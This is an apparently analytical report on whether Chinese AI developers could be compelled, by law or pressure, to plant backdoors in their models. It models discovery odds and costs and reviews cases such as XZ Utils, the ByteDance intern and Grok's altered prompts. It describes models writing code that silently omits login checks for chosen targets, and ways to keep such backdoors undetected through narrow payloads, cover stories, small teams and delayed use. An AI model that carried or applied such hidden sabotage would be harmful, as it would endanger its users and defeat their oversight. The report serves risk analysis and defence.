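Some independent scholars also read the law narrowly. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who writes for the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to require active help collecting information. He pointed out that the penalties apply only to obstruction, and that Article 11 describes the information to be collected as concerning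 foreign-linked acts that endanger China. A missing login check on an American utility's website is hard to fit into that description, unless officials treat the utility as part of a threat.

Soon after the law passed, Tanner (2017) took the opposite view in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, arguing that the law's obligations were ill-defined and open-ended and had moved from defense to offense. Article 10 supports this reading because it lets agencies use whatever means they need, in China and abroad.

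Donald Clarke, a George Washington University professor who specializes in Chinese law, wrote more than ten pages on Zhong Lun's arguments and found them unconvincing. He concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position, according to *Huawei*, a post that reproduces Clarke's note on the paper.

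Huawei also cited a review of Zhong Lun's opinion by Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, which called it a sound analysis but told Yang that the firm was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's warning that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law, and notes that Zhong Lun's founding partner was also a Communist Party official within the firm.

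The narrow reading of the text is reasonable, but it helps a company only if somebody will enforce it against the security services. An unnamed partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China has no path for a lawsuit to do so. In the United States, Microsoft won an appeal against the Justice Department over customer data stored in Dublin, although Congress then changed the law. Carlsson writes that Chinese companies find it hard to refuse the state because of power relations and custom, which long predate 2017. Daum also accepts that a direct request would be difficult to resist, whatever Article 7 means.

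The argument about foreign subsidiaries has little relevance to AI models. DeepSeek trains its models in China, so officials could reach the people able to plant a backdoor without any power over foreign offices.

### What is known about enforcement

No public case shows Chinese officials using the intelligence law to make a company plant a backdoor. Yang also found no public example of a company refusing Beijing's requests for customer data, except by leaving the country. Before the law existed, the American company Yahoo provided information on the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a Chinese court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005.

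This record is hard to interpret because a company that complied would have to keep quiet, and so would one that persuaded officials to drop the idea.

The best evidence about AI developers comes from orders to censor models rather than backdoor them. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that endangers the state. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, writes that developers have to keep politically sensitive data out of training and build in filters, and that these controls can persist when people abroad adapt the models. Chinese companies comply even though the censorship embarrasses them in foreign markets.

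That shows officials can make developers change their models at some commercial cost. But the rules are public and apply to every developer in China, so no company falls behind its domestic competitors by obeying them. A secret order to sabotage one customer's software would put only the company that received it at risk, so its managers would have more reason to object.

### Huawei's promise to refuse

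In 2019, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that self-interest would keep the company from cooperating even if its own government ordered it to. He told foreign reporters in January that he would definitely refuse a government request for customers' information. In a BBC interview the following month, he said Huawei would not install backdoors because it would not risk disgusting its customers all over the world, and that he would close the company if it ever spied.

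Many specialists did not believe he could keep the promise. Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts* cites the New York University law professor Jerome Cohen and Martin Thorley of the University of Nottingham, who both thought Huawei would have to comply. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that whatever the law said, a company that refused would face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister."

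Commercial reasoning also can't fully justify Ren's promise to close Huawei. The owners would certainly lose the whole business by closing it, but if they complied, they would lose that much only if somebody found the backdoor and every customer then left. An owner who cared only about money would therefore always do at least as well by complying. Ren might still keep his word on principle, or he might expect officials to back down before he had to close the company.

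Huawei's public promise to refuse a state order to cooperate tells customers little about what it would do, because a company that intended to comply would say the same thing. But customers would probably punish a company more severely for breaking such a promise than if it had never made one. Several governments restricted Huawei's equipment without waiting for proof, and no AI developer would face exactly the same situation.

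### Comply or refuse

Let *R* be the cost of refusing an order, *G* the reward for obeying it, and *E* the expected loss from a backdoor. A company that complies gains *G* and expects to lose *E*, while one that refuses loses *R*. It therefore complies if

*R* + *G* > *E*.

In the running example, *E* is $1.65 billion. Without an order, *R* is zero, and the state would have to offer more than $1.65 billion. With an order that would make refusing cost the company $1.5 billion, a reward of just over $150 million is enough. If refusing would cost $2 billion, the state does not have to offer anything.

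*R* depends mostly on what officials can do outside the intelligence law, because avoiding two weeks' detention is not worth $1.65 billion to a company. In April 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. A few months earlier, regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group two days before trading, soon after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized them. Neither action punished a refusal to obey an intelligence order, but both show how much officials can cost a company on other grounds. The conglomerate in the earlier example expected to lose about $2.5 billion from a backdoor, so it would comply if it thought that refusing carried a 90 percent chance of a fine like Alibaba's.

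A startup's need for capital can also give the state leverage over it. Moonshot wants to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong, and Chinese companies have to register such listings with the mainland's securities regulator. DeepSeek has accepted state capital. Officials could pressure either company by delaying an approval or ordering an inspection, without putting a threat in writing.

The person who decides how to respond to the order may also bear very little of *E*. A chief executive who owns 10 percent of the company would bear $165 million of a $1.65 billion expected loss, and a salaried manager with no shares would bear almost none of it. Either could be jailed for refusing. The shareholders might want the company to resist, but they would probably never hear about the order.

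### Why the order is cheap for the state

Suppose a backdoor is worth $200 million to an intelligence service, far less than the company would accept to cooperate. If the service can credibly threaten the company with a $2 billion loss, it gets the backdoor without paying. The threat costs the state money only if the company refuses and the state carries it out. A state can therefore compel backdoors that would not be worth buying if it had to compensate the company for its risk.

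The state could also suffer losses, including foreigners' trust in Chinese models. But these differ from the company's losses, and an official who wants access to one utility may not consider them.

Chinese companies have already suffered some harm from powers that officials may never use on them. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that other countries responded to Article 7 by scrutinizing Chinese companies and citizens in general.

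Compensation from the state would weaken the deterrent. If the state covered 80 percent of any damage, the company's expected loss would fall from $1.65 billion to $0.33 billion. But the company could not enforce a secret promise in court, and if the state openly paid a disgraced developer, it would look like a confession. A manager who saw only a 50 percent chance that the state would keep its promise would count on 40 percent coverage, which leaves an expected loss of $0.99 billion.

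Domestic contracts are a more discreet form of compensation. A city government can buy more cloud services from Alibaba without saying why. If such contracts replaced half of what the company lost, its expected loss would fall to about $0.83 billion. Even without compensation, a protected home market limits the damage. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese business could not easily switch to either of them after a scandal.

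### What managers can still do

Commercial stakes still matter under an order because they give the company an argument against complying. Managers can tell officials that testers would probably find the backdoor, and that its discovery would ruin an important export and end the intelligence service's access anyway. The argument is stronger for a company with a lot of foreign business, and officials have some reason to listen because they would share the blame for damaging a national success. They may also hesitate to carry out a threat against a company that the country needs.

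Managers can also offer the state something less damaging than a backdoor. A Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, told Yang that Huawei could not refuse to help with national security investigations, and other lawyers said it would find requests for data stored in China especially hard to resist. DeepSeek could give an agency prompts from its hosted app without changing its published weights. Foreign governments already assume this happens, so customers would be less shocked to learn of it than to learn of a planted backdoor.

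A company can also delay by saying that training has finished, that the trigger does not work reliably, or that the change would make the model worse. Pretending to comply is riskier because the agency knows the trigger and can test the model itself.

It also matters which agency gives the order. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* stresses that only the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, directs military intelligence. Officials who promote AI exports might sympathize with Alibaba but never learn that the military had approached it.

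Someone at the company could leak the order, at great personal risk. Suppose 20 people know about the backdoor and each has a 1 percent chance of eventually exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent, far higher than the chance that random testing would expose a narrow payload. A leak would also be much better evidence of intent. If investigators could prove intent in 90 percent of such cases, the expected loss from leaks alone would be

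0.18 × (0.9 × $10 billion + 0.1 × $1 billion) = $1.64 billion,

about the same as in the base example. If only three people know, the chance of a leak is about 3 percent and the expected loss about $0.27 billion. An agency therefore has good reason to keep the group small, and managers who want to discourage it can insist that the work needs a large team.

### A broad backdoor before a product launch

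Two hypothetical orders show how much depends on the type of backdoor. In both, refusing would cost the company $2 billion, and the state offers no reward for complying.

The first order comes in peacetime, three months before a major release, and requires the company to make its model omit login checks for any American customer. In the earlier calculation, 5,000 tests had a 99.3 percent chance of exposing such a backdoor, so the company expects to lose $5.46 billion if it complies. It does better to refuse, even if refusing costs $2 billion.

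The company probably would not have to refuse outright. Its managers have three months to argue against the order, and their best argument is that the agency would gain almost nothing from a backdoor that somebody discovers within weeks. A sensible official would withdraw the order or ask for something narrower.

Commercial stakes make such an order unlikely, but the state could still get its way by offering more or threatening worse. Complying would cost the company less than refusing if it trusted a promise to cover more than about 63 percent of the damage, or if refusing would cost it more than $5.46 billion. A government willing to close the company could easily impose a loss that large.

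### A narrow backdoor in a military crisis

In the second order, given during a confrontation over Taiwan, the state tells the company to release an update that omits the login check for one power utility supplying an American base. Testing had about a 0.5 percent chance of exposing such a payload, and an investigation after an attack raised that to about 1 percent. The expected loss is then $55 million if investigators can prove intent half the time, and $19 million if they can prove it one time in ten.

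| Order | Chance of discovery | Chance of proof | Expected loss | Expected loss if the state covers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, before a launch | 99.3% | 50% | $5.46 billion | $2.73 billion |
| Base example | 30% | 50% | $1.65 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Narrow, in a crisis | 1% | 50% | $0.055 billion | $0.028 billion |
| Narrow, with a good cover story | 1% | 10% | $0.019 billion | $0.010 billion |

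A company facing a $2 billion penalty for refusing the narrow order would comply, because its expected loss from complying would be far smaller. Complying would still be cheaper if refusing cost only $100 million. The risk of leaks would raise the expected loss from complying, but if three people knew the secret, that loss would remain far below $2 billion.

The state would also have stronger legal powers in a crisis. A revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on October 1, 2026. The law requires organizations to complete their assigned tasks once the state decides to mobilize (official text in 党建网, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures and report to the legislature at the same time. Companies that supply technology, data or software for military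 production must give that production priority.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the wording of China's revised defense mobilization law may let Beijing use it in situations short of war, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The revision also lets the government expropriate private property, where the old version mentioned only requisition. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), a Polish analysis, notes that mobilization now extends to private companies and electronic data, but finds no sign that Beijing is planning a particular attack.

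The law promises compensation, but perhaps not for lost customers, the loss a developer would fear most. It covers direct economic losses from military research, production and maintenance tasks, and a separate chapter covers civilian resources that the state expropriates or requisitions. A developer could struggle to show that a backdoored model falls under either provision, or that customers who left two years later were a direct loss. During a crisis, though, its managers would have little time to raise this problem, and some might want to help their country anyway.

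Timing is the main obstacle for the state. Once a contractor has downloaded a model, nobody in China can change that copy, so an order given during a crisis works only if the contractor installs a new version before the crisis ends. Many companies test a new model for weeks before using it. An intelligence service that wanted reliable access would therefore have to give the order long before the crisis, when managers still had time to object and a full foreign business to protect. This would not protect users much against a narrow backdoor, because the company's expected loss from one is small even in peacetime.

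## Beijing's own interest in trusted Chinese models

An intelligence service that can threaten a developer with a $2 billion loss can override the developer's fear of a scandal. But China itself also profits when foreigners trust its models, and the discovery of a backdoor would put that profit at risk. Officials who cared about the national loss might not order one.

### Openness and control in official policy

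The main policy text is *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The council told ministries and local governments to support open-source AI communities, build an ecosystem open to the world, and develop projects and tools with "international influence." It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. A companion plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), promises a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and better safety and security governance in the same sentence.

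President Xi Jinping also paired openness with control when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), made four points. The first was to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing," and the second was to keep AI "secure and controllable," with laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent abuse. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that the speech did not endorse open weights unconditionally, and that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Neither point concerns what China's own intelligence agencies may do with a model.

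Xi also urged other countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a remark that Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets as aimed at the United States. China's industry ministry made a security claim of its own in July, saying that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "security back-door vulnerability," according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI*. Proof of a backdoor in a Chinese model would make Xi's complaint hard to sustain and the ministry's warning look hypocritical.

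The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system.

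*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier. The bank offered its members finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models.

### Standards, cloud customers, standing and dependence

China hopes that countries using its models will also adopt its technical standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, calls this "using technology to carry rules." He expects countries that accept a free, capable model to accept the standards and norms that come with it, and he thinks this approach is more persuasive than promoting the rules alone.

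Demand for cloud computing is the most direct commercial benefit. The Takshashila Institution describes open release as partly a long-term effort to spread Chinese cloud infrastructure, and Webster notes that people who build on Qwen may bring more business to China's cloud companies.

The diplomatic benefit is harder to measure. Webster thinks people who build on Chinese technology may view China more favorably, especially while American companies keep even their older models closed. China can also present its free models to poorer countries as a tool for their development.

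Of the benefits to Beijing, foreign dependence on Chinese models worries Washington most. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this approach to Huawei's strategy in telecom equipment, with free weights creating demand for the paid products around them.

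A backdoor scandal would threaten all four benefits, but some of China's reasons for publishing weights do not depend on foreign trust. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the best domestic models, which helps them replace Nvidia's chips. Chinese banks, government offices and the military can also run published models offline on classified data.

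### A shared reputation

The economist Jean Tirole showed in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) how cheating by some members of a group can harm the rest. In his model, customers know each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by how the group has behaved. After a wave of cheating, customers also distrust new members, who then gain little by being honest. Some of them start cheating too, so the group's bad reputation can last after the original cheaters have left.

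Tirole's assumption about imperfect records fits AI models well, since customers can't inspect the weights. A state order would also give customers a better reason to generalize from one company to another than his model requires. A backdoor that Moonshot planted for its own profit would reveal little about Alibaba, but if officials had forced Moonshot to plant it, customers would know that the same officials could force Alibaba.

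Foreigners already judge Chinese developers partly as a group. Cheung and Wang quote Zixuan Li of Zhipu on Chinese companies in the American market: "people just don't accept your API." The House committees open their report by comparing Chinese AI models in general to Chinese telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment.

As an illustration with invented numbers, assume China has ten developers with foreign business. Proof of a backdoor costs the guilty one $10 billion, as in the running example, and each of the other nine $3 billion. China then loses $37 billion, 3.7 times the guilty company's loss. If unproven suspicion causes losses in the same proportion, the company's expected loss of $1.65 billion implies one of about $6.1 billion for China.

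But if customers blamed only the guilty developer, many would switch to another Chinese one, and China could lose less than the company. If the other nine Chinese developers picked up 60 percent of the lost business, a proven backdoor would cost China only $4 billion, and its expected loss would be $0.66 billion.

Customers can tell developers apart when they have evidence to do so. Booz Allen's tests found a large gap in Qwen's code but none in Kimi's, and a company could reasonably switch from Qwen to Kimi on that basis. If a state order to plant a backdoor were proven, such tests would be less reassuring, because a narrow backdoor could pass them. The larger national loss is therefore more plausible if investigators trace a backdoor to the state, and the smaller one if the company acted alone or hid the order.

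Neither figure includes the damage to China's diplomatic standing, which would depend on the victim. Some WAICO members, such as Russia, might not mind a Chinese operation against an American utility. Indonesia or Brazil might mind more, and any member would be alarmed to find that the backdoor targeted its own ministries.

### Who in Beijing would bear the loss

A national loss restrains an intelligence agency only if the agency takes it into account. Let *V* be what the backdoor is worth to the agency, *N* the country's expected loss, and *s* the share of that loss that matters to whoever gives the order. The agency goes ahead if

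*V* > *s* × *N*.

The table uses the larger national loss and the earlier example of a backdoor worth $200 million to an intelligence agency. The last column shows how much of the national loss the agency would have to take into account before it called off the operation.

| Backdoor | Company's expected loss | China's expected loss | Share the agency must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, 99.3% chance of discovery | $5.46 billion | $20.2 billion | 1% |
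| Base example, 30% | $1.65 billion | $6.1 billion | 3% |
| Narrow, 1% | $0.055 billion | $0.20 billion | 98% |
| Narrow, 1%, with a good cover story | $0.019 billion | $0.07 billion | More than all of it |

Even an agency that cares very little about exports has reason to avoid a backdoor that testers are likely to find. But the risk of losing exports would deter it from planting a narrow payload only if it cared about those exports almost as much as about its own mission. With a good cover story, the operation would be worthwhile even for a government that gave full weight to lost exports.

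Outsiders can't easily tell how large *s* is in practice. The people who would feel the loss of foreign customers work mainly in economic ministries, which a military intelligence officer may never consult. Senior leaders could force agencies to consider the whole country's interests, but only if those leaders hear about the operation beforehand. A scandal would also hurt the careers of the officials responsible, which might make them more cautious than concern for exports alone would.

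The American record suggests that export interests may not deter a government from backdooring its own country's technology. The United States also profited enormously from foreign trust in its technology when the NSA reportedly paid RSA $10 million. Any concern in Washington about the risk to American exports did not stop the payment. Most foreign customers stayed with American vendors after Snowden's disclosures, so a Chinese official who studied the episode might conclude that a country can survive such a scandal.

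China has also shown that it will give up business for the sake of security. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But that was a public decision to keep technology at home, and secretly attacking foreign customers would be far more provocative.

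In a military crisis, the value of access, *V*, rises and the national loss, *N*, probably falls. If access to a utility that supplies an American base became worth $2 billion, the agency would have to count about 10 percent of the national loss, instead of 1 percent, before even the broad backdoor looked like a mistake. Sanctions might already have cut Chinese developers off from their Western customers, so they would have less business to lose in a scandal. China could still lose customers and allies elsewhere, which would matter particularly if it hoped to keep them out of the conflict.

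### Whether dependence is worth protecting or exploiting

Foreign dependence on Chinese models, which the House committees treat as a danger, could also make China more careful. If China expects decades of cloud sales and influence, it has a reason not to risk them on a single operation, and that reason grows stronger as more foreigners depend on its models.

This interest is a stronger deterrent to repeated backdooring than to a single operation. If each narrow operation has an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of 20 is discovered is about 18 percent. A leader who oversaw all 20 might well forbid them, but the head of one agency, considering one valuable target, would weigh only the 1 percent risk. China has both civilian and military intelligence services, and neither necessarily knows how much risk the other has already taken.

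A state could also plant a backdoor and save it for a war. In the earlier example, a single attack roughly doubled the narrow payload's chance of discovery. Waiting avoids that added risk until the backdoor is used. A state cautious about foreign trade would then leave the backdoor unused for years, and during that time users could not tell the model from a clean one.

Dependence also lets China apply pressure openly, without secretly sabotaging a customer. It can raise prices, tighten licenses or keep the next model at home. This pressure has limits when the models are open, because nobody can switch off a copy that a foreign company has already downloaded. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese scholars value open weights at home for this reason, since a company that relies on a closed model is at the mercy of its owner. Foreign users of Qwen have the same protection, so they depend on China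 mainly for upgrades, related tools and cloud services.

A government that wants to punish a country or win a trade concession therefore has better tools than a backdoor. But raising prices would not give an intelligence service access to one utility's records. For that kind of spying, widespread use of Chinese models mainly increases the number of targets running them. National self-interest makes it doubtful that China would sabotage foreign users routinely or on a large scale, but it does little to rule out attacks on a few carefully chosen targets.

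### Proposals to limit foreign access

In mid-2026 Chinese officials began discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in July that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings on this with Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The restrictions might apply only to future models. Chinese authorities were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and wanted to keep valuable technology in China.

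TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* cites a Financial Times report on a more specific proposal, which would stop foreigners from downloading the top models' weights but still let them use the models online. Chinese legal scholars had already been debating a similar idea. At a roundtable convened by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only have to file paperwork for basic open-source technology but undergo a security assessment for frontier technology. Under his proposal, they would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security.

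Open releases continued during these discussions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and Webster infers that officials did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little because few people have the computers to run them. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego as saying that China may decide its strongest models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form, once they pose cyber and biological risks close to those of Mythos.

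On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that running a listed model on a foreign customer's own machines could require permission, but using it through an API, app or website would not. Open-source exports could qualify for automatic licenses, and the controls would not cover technology already public.

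*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives further details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The limits for large models include more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. A successor as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter limit. The draft would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data."

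Exporters had to start registering immediately, although the rules were not final. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so the approval mainly shows that the government wants to oversee how the underlying technology leaves the country.

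Public consultation closed on November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list. The draft is milder than the ideas officials discussed in the summer, and most models can still be exported. The approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that open release will continue for now, but Beijing would have a procedure for stopping it.

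### Fewer published weights

If China did keep its best weights at home, outsiders would have no copies to test for years or use to replay an attack. A developer could also serve a sabotaged model to one customer and the normal one to everyone else.

On the other hand, a developer that sells all its foreign access as a service would have more income to lose. Say that closing the weights cuts the chance of discovery from 30 to 10 percent but doubles the company's losses, to $20 billion if investigators prove intent and $2 billion if they do not. Its expected loss is then

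0.1 × (0.5 × $20 billion + 0.5 × $2 billion) = $1.1 billion,

a third less than the original $1.65 billion. The restraint would become stronger only if losses grew by a larger factor than the chance of discovery fell.

Losses might not grow in the West if Li is right that customers there will not accept a Chinese API. Those customers would leave before any scandal, so there would be no income from them to lose and no opportunity to attack them. Poorer countries might have fewer alternatives, but Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that restrictions could undermine Beijing's claim to offer them an open development tool. Chinese leaders would then have less goodwill to protect in those countries too.

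If foreign users moved to hosted models, an intelligence service could also reach more of their prompts without a backdoor. But it would still have to sabotage a model to put a flaw in a utility's website.

Export registration could also work in the opposite direction, by giving the officials who approve a model for release abroad a personal reason to ask what is in its weights. If foreigners find a backdoor in an approved model, they are more likely to blame the government as well as the developer. But the officials could not find a narrow backdoor by testing any more easily than foreigners can, and the intelligence services would have no obligation to tell them about one.

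## Employees and infiltrated agents who act without the company

A developer can release a backdoored model even if none of its managers decided to plant a backdoor. One engineer with access to the training data may be able to do it. If that engineer owns 0.01 percent of the company, their share of the $1.65 billion expected loss in the base example is $165,000. For the narrow payload, which had an expected loss of $55 million, their share is $5,500. An employee without shares bears none of the loss directly, although they might lose their job in a scandal.

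Most people worry more about prison than about commercial or reputational damage. *AI Integrity* notes that insiders could face prosecution and civil suits, but still rates insider attacks as moderately likely because staff already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Post-training data may be especially exposed to insiders. Most of it is private, so an attacker needs inside access, and companies probably check it less carefully than text from the public web.

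### Grudges, recruits and saboteurs

An employee with a grudge may want to hurt the company, so the prospect of a scandal could encourage them. But a narrow backdoor is an odd way to take revenge, because almost nobody would notice it. Ruining an expensive training run would be quicker and more satisfying.

Chinese intelligence could secretly recruit or threaten one engineer instead of giving the company a formal order. Managers who know about an order can object, delay or insist on a large team. If they don't know about the backdoor, their fear of losing customers has no influence on the plan. The engineer would want to keep the backdoor hidden, and would have little reason to fear prosecution at home unless the agency later disowned them.

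A foreign intelligence service might instead want people to find the backdoor. It could have its agent plant a conspicuous one that seemed to serve Beijing, then tip off a researcher. If discovery is certain, the developer in the running example loses an average of $5.5 billion. A service that valued each dollar of that damage at one cent would value the operation at $55 million. Developers with more valuable reputations are therefore more attractive targets for this kind of sabotage.

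Nobody appears to have documented such an operation against an AI developer. The foreign service would also risk a scandal, and it has easier ways to embarrass Alibaba, such as publicizing the uneven security of Qwen3-Coder's code. Still, an accused company could raise this possibility, and outsiders would struggle to rule it out.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance said that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of one of its AI models that summer. It had dismissed the intern in August but commented publicly only after a report spread on WeChat, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) cites an internal memo alleging that Tian tampered with code in June and July out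 of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

Tian repeatedly denied this, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police, according to a company insider cited in Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). The award was for a paper on generating images that Tian wrote with colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University.

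The dismissal and the lawsuit are confirmed, but no verdict appears to be public, so Tian's responsibility and the motive remain allegations. Mo and Goh (2024) reported for Reuters that ByteDance called rumors of damage to more than 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated." The company said the interference had affected only a research project.

Nobody has accused Tian of planting a backdoor. Sabotage that disrupts training tends to show up in the results. An insider who removed one customer's login check would be harder to detect, because the rest of the model would work normally. ByteDance kept the matter quiet for about two months and might have said nothing without the leak. Other developers may have had similar incidents that never became public.

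### Two years inside XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its maintainer, Lasse Collin, small, useful improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin, an unpaid volunteer with health problems, to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

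In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers without logging in. About five weeks later, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging into a test machine took half a second too long, and traced the delay to XZ. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora and Debian, two widely used Linux systems.

The code proves that the backdoor was deliberate, and the project's records show that the Jia Tan account added it, but not who controlled the account. Kaspersky's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* leaves open whether one person or a small team ran the whole operation. It also considers the possibility that Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom others turned early in 2024. Background checks on new staff would not catch someone who was turned after joining.

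The times of Jia Tan's changes are an ambiguous clue. Securelist notes that the malicious changes came at unusual hours for that account, which could mean that a second person was using it or that Jia Tan was in a hurry. A participant on the mailing list of Openwall (2024), a security project, pointed out that setting a false time zone is much easier than faking working hours. More than two years later, Mastronardi (2026) wrote in *Half a Second* that nobody had identified the operator and perhaps nobody ever would.

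Jia Tan, the pseudonymous developer behind the XZ backdoor, could abandon the name and lose only two years of work. Disappearing would be harder for a Moonshot employee, who has a payroll record and colleagues who know their face. However, the XZ backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins, and specialists could then analyze its hidden code. A model that omits one login check from the code it writes causes no such delay, and its weights contain no separate piece of code to examine.

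### Unauthorized changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unapproved changes for two scandals involving its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. Both concerned the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places ahead of a user's conversation. Changing a system prompt does not alter the weights, and a company can reverse the change within minutes. These were not backdoors, but they show how a company can shift the blame to its staff.

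In February users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI "pushed the change without asking" (Reason, 2025) and had thought it would help (Fortune, 2025). If so, one well-meaning employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

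In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized modification and said that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. His accusation does not show that he or any other manager ordered the change, and there appears to be no public evidence of such an order.

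xAI has therefore confirmed that somebody changed the instructions, but outsiders have only its word that the changes were unauthorized. After the May incident it promised tighter review, round-the-clock monitoring and public copies of Grok's prompts. Two months later came the scandal described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI's explanation quoted a line from the prompt about not being afraid to offend people, but Willison found that this line was missing from the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, so it was not a reliable record of what Grok's instructions had been.

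The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the July scandal. At least one large customer either accepted the company's explanations or did not mind much.

### Guarding the training pipeline

A company's commercial stakes can still affect insiders indirectly, because managers who fear a scandal have a reason to watch their staff. *AI Integrity* recommends limiting who can change training data, requiring more than one person to approve changes, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly edit. Developers should also check that the model they release is the one they approved.

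Suppose 200 people can change a model's training data, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18 percent. Cutting the group to 20 people lowers it to about 2 percent.

The company has the least commercial reason to guard against the backdoors that are hardest to find. If customers would blame it as if it had planted the backdoor itself, lowering the risk from insiders saves about $260 million a year in the base example, where the expected loss is $1.65 billion. For the narrow payload, which is harder to find, the expected loss is $55 million and the saving is about $9 million.

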